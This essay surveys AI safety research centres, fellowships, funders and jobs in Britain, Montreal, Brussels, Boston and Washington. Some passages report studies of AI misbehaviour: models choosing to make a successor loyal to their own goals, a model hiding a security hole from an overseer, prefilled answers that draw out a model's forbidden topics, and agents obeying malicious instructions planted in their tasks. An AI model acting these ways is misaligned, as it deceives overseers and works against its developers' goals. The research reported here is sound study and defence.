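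The interviews aren't specific to London. Eighteen of the 25 were with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, many of whom had responded to an earlier article about its hiring problems, so they are probably more frustrated than most. The managers also complained that some applicants used AI to write CVs that matched the advertisement perfectly and then couldn't discuss the experience they had listed, while others had impressive records but did badly in work trials.

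Employers can struggle to find suitable candidates even when there are too many trainees. Researchers in MATS's extension worried about employers that wanted three to five years of engineering experience. A 13-week programme can give someone a paper and a good reference, but it can't provide that much experience. It also trains few managers or operations staff, whom growing organisations also need. More places on research fellowships would mostly add to the competition for junior posts.

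Some alumni create their own jobs. MATS reports that Marius Hobbhahn said Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and about 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have co-founded an organisation that is still active. Pivotal's alumni have founded at least three. MATS added a track for founders in its Autumn 2026 programme, which is a sensible response to a shortage of jobs. But new organisations need money before they can hire, and many will probably ask Coefficient Giving, which has already paid for much of their founders' training.

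## Cambridge in England and smaller centres in other countries

Cambridge is about an hour from London by train, and its research centre on human extinction is older than London's government institute. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the university in 2012. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* describes how they announced it before they had premises or long-term funding. Price then sought help from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and they sent a first grant application to the European Research Council the following January. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers didn't start until September 2015.

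CSER also studies biological and environmental dangers, so only some of its researchers work on AI. CSER's *About us* lists a full-time team of fourteen, but that figure looks several years old. Research jobs there often depend on a single project. Bobokova's *CSER Opportunity* advertised a post funded from August 2026 to July 2029, about as long as the contracts that Bostrom's researchers had at Oxford.

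In 2016 CSER helped launch the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies the nature, ethics and effects of AI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave it £10 million for ten years. Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley led its branches outside Cambridge, according to the announcement published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The ten years have now passed, so CFI presumably relies increasingly on other grants.

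Both centres have survived, unlike their closest equivalents in Oxford. Since 2023 they have belonged to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also houses a third AI centre. An interdisciplinary institute is probably a safer home for such groups than a philosophy faculty.

### The Meridian office and the ERA fellowship

Much of Cambridge's newer AI safety work takes place outside the university, in a shared office called Meridian. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs courses and research programmes from the office and, in a July 2025 advert for a job there, put the number of people at Meridian at "100+". They included founders of companies and people working on biological threats, so the number of AI safety researchers was lower.

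Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs* records a grant of £717,807 over three years, or about £240,000 a year, for the office, its staff and its events. The whole grant would have covered less than nine months of running Lightcone's old office in Berkeley.

The ERA fellowship brings people to Meridian for ten weeks, pays them £10,000, and provides meals, travel and help with a visa. Fellows choose between technical safety, governance and "technical AI governance", which includes, for example, how a regulator could check a company's claims about its computing power. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the best fellows can stay for at least six more months on full-time funding. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* lists £1,876,458 for two fellowship programmes and a conference.

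ERA used to support research on other global risks as well as AI. It narrowed its focus to AI partly because, it said, Cambridge had plenty of possible mentors on the subject. It also pointed out that four of the six former fellows whose careers it had described worked on AI safety, but admitted that this was little evidence about its other former fellows.

People who have completed a fellowship can spend three to twelve months at Meridian as visiting researchers. Meridian's *Visiting Researcher* invites applications from graduates of MATS and ARENA, so some people move from London to Cambridge after their training. Meridian can also receive grants on behalf of researchers who are not affiliated with a university or nonprofit.

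### Geodesic Research

This system has produced at least one employer. Cameron Tice, a former research manager at ERA, and Puria Radmard, a Cambridge doctoral student, founded Geodesic Research in July 2025, with Meridian handling its grants. Another early member, Kyle O'Brien, came through the ERA fellowship. Geodesic is becoming a separate organisation with a grant from Coefficient Giving. Two recruits are about to start and four more posts are advertised, so it should soon have about ten people.

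Its best-known experiment tests whether language models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus many invented articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI always chose well in the documents used for one of these versions, and always chose badly in those used for the other.

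The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. These are the results for the main set of questions and for a second set that had no matching invented documents:

| What the model read | Bad choices, main set | Bad choices, second set |
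|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The second set matters because the researchers had written the invented documents to fit the main questions, which is close to coaching a student for an exam. On the second set, good examples helped just as much, but the invented bad examples no longer did any harm. The results also bear on the disagreement Rohin Shah described over whether developers should add safety research to a model's training data or filter it out. Filtering helped here, but adding good examples helped much more.

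The benefit lasted through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. Geodesic Research says other researchers who repeated the work have seen alignment get worse during long reinforcement learning, and it is now studying how to prevent this.

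### Cambridge, London and Oxford as one region

The paper's six authors included people from Geodesic, Oxford, Cambridge and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also gave Geodesic about $500,000 worth of computing time. ERA's mentors include people from the institute, GovAI and Google DeepMind. A new scholarship scheme at Cambridge will give its students priority for placements at the institute, according to Connected Cambridge's *Cambridge and DSIT announce prestigious Spärck AI Scholarships*. The scheme aims to take 100 scholars in its first four years.

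London, Oxford and Cambridge work as one region for funding, mentors and second jobs. Someone in Cambridge can have a supervisor in London and a co-author in Oxford without moving. The cities are more separate in daily life. Geodesic strongly prefers its staff to work in Cambridge because it has found that they get more done in person. Oxford and Cambridge have no direct train between them, so London is the natural place to meet. The new BOLD laboratory includes no group from Cambridge.

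Cambridge has long-term research jobs at the university and now at Geodesic, but far fewer than London. Most ERA fellows who want a permanent post will probably have to leave.

### Montreal: a centre built around one scientist

Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, founded the Montreal research institute Mila in 1993. Mila works on AI in general, but Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero, grew out of it and has its office in the same building.

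LawZero launched in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had about 40 staff by July 2026 and that its executive director, Sam Ramadori, could see it reaching 100 within a year. Its backers include the Gates Foundation and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so some of its money passes through California.

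Bengio estimated that the original $30 million would last until about the end of 2026, and faster hiring would have used it up sooner. The Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. Five months later Ramadori was still seeking federal money, partly for computing power.

LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system meant to learn which statements are true and to explain and predict without having goals of its own. Ordinary chatbots learn to imitate what people write, which may include flattery, persuasion and self-preservation. Scientist AI would first be used to guard other companies' AI agents, by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

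The guard would have to be extremely accurate, because nearly everything an agent does is harmless. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, and the guard caught 99% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones, it would stop about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one, and customers might well switch it off. The guard would also need to understand the agent's plans, which may be hard if the agent is the more capable system. In June 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a paper arguing that their design would be "epistemically honest", but that wouldn't be enough if the guard knew too little.

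Montreal has permanent research jobs. LawZero, for example, advertises for mathematicians there in *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research*. But Montreal as a centre depends heavily on Bengio for its ideas and its access to ministers, much as the Future of Humanity Institute depended on Bostrom. Some of Bengio's most influential work doesn't need staff in Montreal. He led the International AI Safety Report 2026, whose secretariat is in the British government. The report is a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, with the support of more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026).

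### Brussels and Singapore: centres built around public bodies

The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024 to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. By June 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

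The EU AI Office has legal powers that the UK AI Security Institute lacks. Since August 2026, developers of general-purpose models have had to answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. But the British institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the whole safety unit in Brussels. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

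Pay is one obstacle to hiring at the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. The top of that range is well below the British institute's current maximum, though the office's staff pay very little tax. The office still recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute, but at that time it had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

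Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, says that nonprofits do part of the work because the office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards. It recommended $500,000 for a team at FAR AI, which has a shared office in Berkeley, so European regulation may create safety jobs in California.

In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to advise the office on general-purpose models, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CFI in Cambridge as their chair. Two of his CFI colleagues are also members, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *CFI members at EU scientific panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of AI models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, seven weeks before the British institute's directors published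 their letter on the subject.

The AI Office has technical jobs for people who want to supervise companies, but much less work for researchers who want to invent and publish new alignment methods.

Singapore's government has mainly brought together researchers from other countries. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) sets out priorities for safety research, and its lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge in England and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority supplied two of the writing coordinators and much of the secretariat. A host that is neither American nor Chinese may find it easier to get people from both countries to take part. Hosting such work can also let a small country influence what others study without employing many researchers, but it does little for a Singaporean who wants a research career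 at home.

### Prague: a centre built around a community

Prague had an AI safety community before it had jobs in the field. Its members have organised a summer school on alignment since 2018, with researchers from abroad coming to teach. Jan Kulveit, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, started the small Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in 2022. In 2025 he and several colleagues argued that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. They said that as AI took over people's work, governments and companies might need people less and so have less reason to look after them.

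Reliable figures for the staff and budget of Kulveit's group are hard to find, as they are for similar communities in Berlin and Zurich. The group shows that such a community can create research jobs if an experienced researcher chooses to live there and a university will host them. There are still only a few of these jobs, so most people who discover AI safety through the summer school will probably have to move to London or California to work on it full-time.

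## Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Northeastern University, all in Boston and Cambridge, have hundreds of AI researchers within a few miles of one another and two of the largest student groups on AI safety. But the area has no big safety employer to match Anthropic in San Francisco or the AI Security Institute in London. Most of the work falls to professors and their students, who eventually graduate.

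### Research at MIT and Northeastern

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who did his doctorate at Berkeley with Stuart Russell among his advisers, leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. The group studies how to make AI systems do what people want when nobody can fully specify it, and how outsiders can check a system's safety. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, trained there. Another MIT team maintains public databases of AI risks, remedies and incidents in which AI has caused harm. MIT also worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington to map AI laws and the risks they address.

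The physicist Max Tegmark runs a group that studies the internal workings of neural networks. In 2025 he, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni published *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a paper on how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They treated supervision as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and rated both sides with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. In one of their four games, a model hid a security hole in a program and the overseer had to find it.

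The researchers measured how skill at each game rose with a model's general ability. They calculated the best results from a chain of supervision, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one. When the last system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer, supervision succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. These percentages come from curves fitted to the games, so a real chain could do better or worse. The results give some support to the debate research at Google DeepMind, although supervision still failed almost half the time in the debate game.

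David Bau at Northeastern also works on interpretability. He leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service funded with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write experiments on an ordinary computer, and the service runs them remotely on a large model and returns the model's internal activity. University groups can rarely afford the hardware to run such experiments themselves.

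In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Bau and three colleagues looked for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. Their program wrote the opening words of the model's answer so that the model would continue by listing forbidden topics, then used those topics to search for more. They first tried it on Tulu 3, a small model whose public safety training data let them check the results, and it found 31 of 36 known topics within 1,000 prompts. In a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, they found signs of training to censor political subjects. Outside auditors could use this method without the developer's help if they can write the start of the model's answers.

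Northeastern also takes part in CRAIG, a responsible-AI centre led by four universities. The philosopher John Basl, who represents Northeastern there, says in Northeastern Global News' *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern’s groundbreaking responsible AI center* that companies are equipped to comply with existing laws but not to handle wider questions. CRAIG passes such problems from industry to academics. Most concern issues with current uses of AI, such as privacy, rather than loss of control.

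### Harvard and the Kempner Institute

Harvard's largest investment in AI research is the Kempner Institute, which the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative funded with $500 million in 2021. It studies intelligence in brains and machines and has one of the larger academic computing clusters. Sham Kakade, one of its directors, works on the theory of machine learning. The institute does general AI research, like BOLD in Oxford, and safety is not its main focus.

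Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who run Harvard's Insight + Interaction Lab, study how to show people what a model is doing internally. In 2024 their group found that chatbots form internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and wealth. When the researchers set the wealth estimate to "low", the model became more likely to recommend cheap flights in response to the same question.

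Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, taught a course on AI alignment and safety in autumn 2025. Harvard's course evaluation (2025) records 65 students, and those who rated the course gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. The number of students is more interesting than the rating because a course for credit can reach people who would never join a club about AI risk.

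Harvard's lawyers and policy researchers have a broader idea of safety. In an open-house handout, the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Harvard's institute for the study of the internet, announced work on controls for AI agents and on the disagreements between people who want faster AI, people who want safer AI and sceptics of both. *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) describes the institute's newest programme, which concerns children and teenagers. The Harvard Kennedy School, a school of government, focuses more on catastrophe. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) describes the school's "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out why. The conclusion was that companies must act now.

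### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the best-known safety organisation from the Boston area, has mostly left it. Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn founded FLI in 2014 and held its launch event at MIT that May. Krakovna was then a doctoral student at Harvard, and Tallinn had helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in England two years earlier.

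FLI was important early on as a funder. In 2015, with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, it gave about $7 million to 37 research projects, when academics had almost nowhere else to apply for AI safety grants. It later became better known for campaigning, above all for its 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

FLI now uses an address in Campbell, California, and its policy staff work in places such as Washington and Brussels. Aguirre, who runs FLI, is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Krakovna went to DeepMind in London. Tegmark is still at MIT, where he is faculty adviser to the student safety group.

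### How the student groups work

The Harvard group began in spring 2022 with about 15 students who met weekly to read papers. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* attributes much of its early success to small things, such as good food and a message to each member before most meetings. That autumn its members expanded it into two organisations, one at Harvard, now called the AI Safety Student Team, and one at MIT, called MIT AI Alignment.

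*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes the organisers' first large course. More than 230 people applied, about 130 enrolled and about 60 were still attending towards the end. More people dropped out at MIT, where the group had no office and met in scattered classrooms. The organisers also thought they had scheduled the most popular material, on interpretability, too late, as it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had left.

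They recruited through friends and advanced mathematics and computing classes, and presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem, with less emphasis on its moral importance. They also had people do the reading during two-hour meetings instead of at home, which improved comprehension and discussion. MIT's course still sets no homework.

Students now start with an eight-week course. At Harvard, over a hundred people have typically applied each semester and about half have been admitted, according to AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. The Harvard group also teaches a policy course for students of both universities. At MIT, about ten people meet weekly with two experienced members over a free dinner. MIT AI Alignment invites beginners to apply but prefers MIT students, according to its *Get Involved*.

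Those who finish can apply for membership. Members get an office open day and night, weekly discussions of new research and conversations with visiting researchers. MIT's group also gives members free computing power and accepts independent researchers and students from other universities in the area. A bootcamp held outside term teaches engineering skills to people who need them, following ARENA's curriculum from London.

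MIT AI Alignment says it has more than 300 active members. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team has had around 95, from the undergraduate college and five graduate schools, according to its *AISST Membership Application*. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Harvard group says it has a high bar for membership and the MIT group may count people who only attend events. The Harvard group had 35 members from both universities when The Harvard Crimson wrote about it in March 2023.

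### What the students produce

The first research programme, in late 2022, matched 20 students with mentors. One organiser thought most of its value came from teaching people to do research, and that some of the projects were probably useless for alignment.

Members of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team wrote more than 24 papers and policy reports in one summer, according to *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024). In one of them, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors can't judge a model's safety from its answers alone and need to see its internal workings and how its developer trained it. Gabriel Wu and Nikola Jurković surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates and found that 40% thought the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

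The total is somewhat generous, since the summary includes three papers on medical scanning and several authors were postdocs or doctoral students who would have published anyway. MIT's group similarly credits 43 papers to its members and alumni, and some alumni presumably wrote theirs after leaving. Both figures show that the groups include capable researchers, but neither measures how much safety research the groups caused.

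### The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

Students graduate every year, so student groups have trouble running offices and payrolls. Four organisers of the early groups founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) in late 2022 to take on that work. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* calls CBAI the parent organisation of both groups and names Coefficient Giving as a funder.

The grants are large for student clubs. Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, listed $1,170,000 for the two groups' running costs in October 2024 (*Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*). That is more than the Meridian office in Cambridge, England, received for three years. Good Ventures had listed $550,000 a year earlier for work with Harvard students. Open Philanthropy also recommended $612,470 for MIT's group and its office. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment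 Initiative* grant and smaller grants for office rent, bootcamps and a conference on artificial general intelligence bring the total to about $3.4 million. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, the groups would probably lose their offices and full-time support, but they could still meet in classrooms, as MIT's did in 2022.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) also runs weekend workshops in Essex, a small town north of Boston. Its job advertisement for a *Workshops and Events Lead* describes five workshops a year, each with about 40 participants and ten guests, and a plan to expand to eight. That would raise the number of participant places from about 200 to about 320 a year.

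Its paid fellowships began in summer 2025. The spring 2026 programme had up to 15 places and paid each fellow $8,000 for ten weeks, plus free housing, weekday meals and up to $10,000 of computing power. Fellows see their mentor for an hour or two a week, and those with a local mentor are expected to work in the mentor's laboratory at least one day a week. Most London programmes work from a shared office, so they can't easily offer time in a mentor's laboratory.

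The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) planned a cohort of 30 for summer 2026, according to AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, and raised the pay to $10,000 for nine weeks. Its job advertisement *Program Lead, AIxBio* lists a salary of $110,000 to $130,000 for someone to start a fellowship on AI and biological threats. Even after this growth, CBAI's spring and summer programmes together had at most 45 places in 2026, compared with 120 in MATS's summer cohort alone.

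About half of the first cohort of fellows received money to continue their research for one to four months, according to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI)'s *CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. Some fellows published papers at major machine learning conferences, and others started a research group. CBAI doesn't give the number who found jobs, so its results are harder to judge than those of MATS or ARENA.

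The spring programme required fellows to already have permission to work in the United States. Foreign students at American universities can often get this through their student visas. A researcher in India or Brazil usually can't, and would do better to apply to LASR Labs in London or ERA in Cambridge, England, which help with visas.

### Where the graduates go

CBAI says some of its first fellows went to Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, and to Constellation and Redwood Research in Berkeley. MIT's group lists six employers of its members and alumni: five with main offices in the Bay Area (OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood and the AI Futures Project) and one in the federal government, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

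Individual members' careers follow the same pattern. Wu, a former director of the Harvard group, is now an alignment researcher at OpenAI and mentors trainees in the Bay Area, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. Samuel Marks, who organised the first large reading course and was a postdoc at Northeastern, went to Anthropic. Xander Davies, one of CBAI's founders, went to London's AI Security Institute. Ben Edelman finished a Harvard doctorate and took a fellowship at the American institute. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* lists student leaders from both Harvard and MIT, so some go to Cambridge, England, for training.

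Organisations tend to advertise the alumni with the most impressive jobs, and in AI safety most of those jobs are in California. People who stayed in Boston for a doctorate or an ordinary software job are less likely to be mentioned. No public count of all former members seems to exist, so the share who leave is unknown. But most of those who wanted a full-time safety job after university probably didn't find one locally.

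The workshops may also encourage people to leave. *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026), by a Carnegie Mellon student, describes a workshop in March 2026 where only one of the second day's speakers came from a university. The others came from companies, nonprofits and groups that recruit for the field. Many people there expected AI to automate research within two or three years. If they are right, someone who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish too late to help, and should join a company or nonprofit at once. The student had wanted an academic career and left the workshop less sure of its value, but still planned to go to graduate school.

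This argument is particularly awkward for Boston, whose greatest strength is doctoral training. Bau, the only academic speaker, instead advised people to start a doctorate only when they have something they badly want to teach others. If progress is slower than the workshop's participants expected, the field will need people with that depth of training. They could also try the approaches that Geoffrey Irving thinks companies neglect.

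### Is a Boston hub overdue?

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* places Boston in a second tier of cities, after San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. It proposes more shared offices, where new organisations, independent researchers and remote employees could work together. Someone with a family and a house in Boston might then change careers without moving to California. A reader replied that a hub in Boston was "long overdue".

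The essay also gives reasons against new hubs. They cost money, the few people able to run one well have other valuable work to do, and drawing researchers away from the main centres might do more harm than good. A hub also needs both an office and a community, and each is hard to establish without the other. Boston has largely solved this last problem, with hundreds of interested students, two student offices, monthly networking events and regular rationalist meetups.

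Boston lacks AI safety employers. Another shared office would help remote workers and people starting organisations, but it wouldn't by itself create jobs for this year's graduates. A few research nonprofits with ten or twenty permanent jobs each would help more, and the example of Geodesic in Cambridge, England, suggests that local fellowship graduates can start one with a funder's support. Closer ties with professors would also help, although some academics distrust the safety community. In September 2026 CBAI and FAR AI planned the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* for faculty, postdocs and doctoral students.

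Companies may change the situation sooner. Petersen (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies* that some state and local officials welcomed Anthropic's plans to grow in Cambridge, while others worried about job losses and hacking by AI agents. A month later, Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had helped the university get access to Anthropic's models, joined the trust that can appoint most of the company's board. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he remains on the faculty.

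Anthropic's expansion will make Boston a safety hub only if the company puts safety researchers there. In April 2026, fewer than a third of its London staff worked on safety. But even 20 safety jobs in Cambridge would give graduates a reason to stay, which few of them have now.

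## Washington's AI policy organisations

Most AI safety work in Washington is directed at the government. Researchers write papers for officials, advocates lobby and draft bills, and a fellowship sends technical experts to Congress and federal agencies. The Commerce Department also has a centre that tests frontier models, but it is much smaller than the British government's institute in London.

### Research for officials

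Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research-funding arm, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in January 2019. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million over five years, about ten times its five-year grant to Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley. The money paid for data scientists and translators as well as policy analysts. CSET translates Chinese policy documents, studies the supply of AI researchers and computer chips, and runs the observatory that counts academic articles on AI safety.

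Much of this work concerns competition with China rather than loss of control over AI. CSET's researchers argued early on that the United States and its allies could slow China's progress in AI because their companies made the machines needed to produce advanced chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of both the chips and the machines. Two former CSET scholars, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, were working on technology policy in the White House at the time. Officials had military reasons of their own for the restrictions, so it's hard to say how much CSET influenced the decision.

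Matheny joined the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND the following year. RAND has nearly 2,000 staff, a headquarters in California and a large office near the Pentagon. Most of its income comes from federal contracts. AI is a small part of its work, but Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023, mainly for research on AI and biological threats.

In a RAND experiment published in January 2024, small teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The models dated from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to current ones. A second RAND study, on protecting a model's weights from theft, is probably less dated. It described 38 methods of attack and five levels of security, each designed to withstand a more capable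 attacker than the last.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is much smaller, and many of its staff work remotely. In 2023 it grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to effective altruism. In one of its first reports, IAPS estimated how many AI chips might be reaching China through smuggling and proposed ways to stop it. Like GovAI, IAPS trains newcomers through a fellowship.

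### Drafting bills and lobbying

American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, so some safety groups have a separate organisation for it. The San Francisco-based Center for AI Safety lobbies in Washington through its Action Fund. The fund has asked Congress for more money for the government's AI testing centre. It also co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

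Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on both present and catastrophic harms. Encode began as a youth movement and now lobbies in Washington and several states. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a response by its head, Anthony Aguirre, to the previous day's New York Times report that the White House was considering a group to oversee testing of models before release. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Aguirre took the plan as an admission that large technology companies can't regulate themselves.

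In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy proposed a complete bill that would have required companies to get a federal licence to develop the most dangerous models. Congress never took up the bill, and the centre closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. Other small advocacy groups face a similar risk, because most depend on a few donors who may prefer less ambitious proposals.

### How the Horizon fellowship works

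Remco Zwetsloot, a former CSET researcher, started the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022, with Open Philanthropy as its main early funder. The institute's fellowship is for people who know about AI, biotechnology or another new technology and want to work in government.

Horizon's staff choose fellows through written applications and interviews. The fellows then take a part-time course on how Congress and federal agencies work. Horizon introduces them to possible hosts, which may be congressional offices, committees, agencies or think tanks. The hosts hold their own interviews and decide whom to take. Fellows then work full-time under their host's supervision for up to two years.

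Horizon generally pays the fellow, so the host gets an expert for free. This appeals to Congress, where a House member may employ only 18 permanent staff to cover every subject. The fellow gets experience and contacts that are otherwise hard to acquire in mid-career.

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was in effect paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows across Washington, some in offices that were writing AI laws. Critics told him that the fellows could steer Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present problems such as bias. They also suspected a commercial motive. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, and Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind most of its grants, had invested in Anthropic. Strict licensing of powerful models might protect both companies from smaller competitors.

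Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda, did not tell fellows what to work on and let hosts choose their fellows. Its defenders could add that outside groups have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in the Senate with support from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

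Horizon's reply addresses the accusation that a donor gives fellows orders, for which Bordelon had little evidence, but not the concern about selection. Congress has too few specialists, so a funder that pays only for experts in certain subjects affects which subjects get attention, even if every fellow is scrupulous. The suspicion of commercial motives is weaker, because many people in these organisations want rules that would cost OpenAI and Anthropic money. But the financial links were real, and they still make it harder for people from this network to be accepted as neutral experts.

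### The government's testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week as the summit at Bletchley Park. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency in the Maryland suburbs that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST isn't a regulator, so the institute, like the British one, depended on companies' cooperation.

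Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Paul Christiano, formerly of the Alignment Research Center, led its work on AI safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. Later that year it tested models from both companies jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute.

President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and Kelly left soon afterwards. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and gave more attention to foreign models. In September it reported that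 agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were about 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

A year later, the administration returned to the idea of reviewing models before release. According to Fortune (2026), Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. In June he signed a revised order, under which developers who volunteer give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before other trusted partners receive it. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

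The centre gained an important role in this review but had little money and no stable leadership. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged the government to give it more money and support.

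In autumn 2026 the centre received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser and his cybersecurity director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

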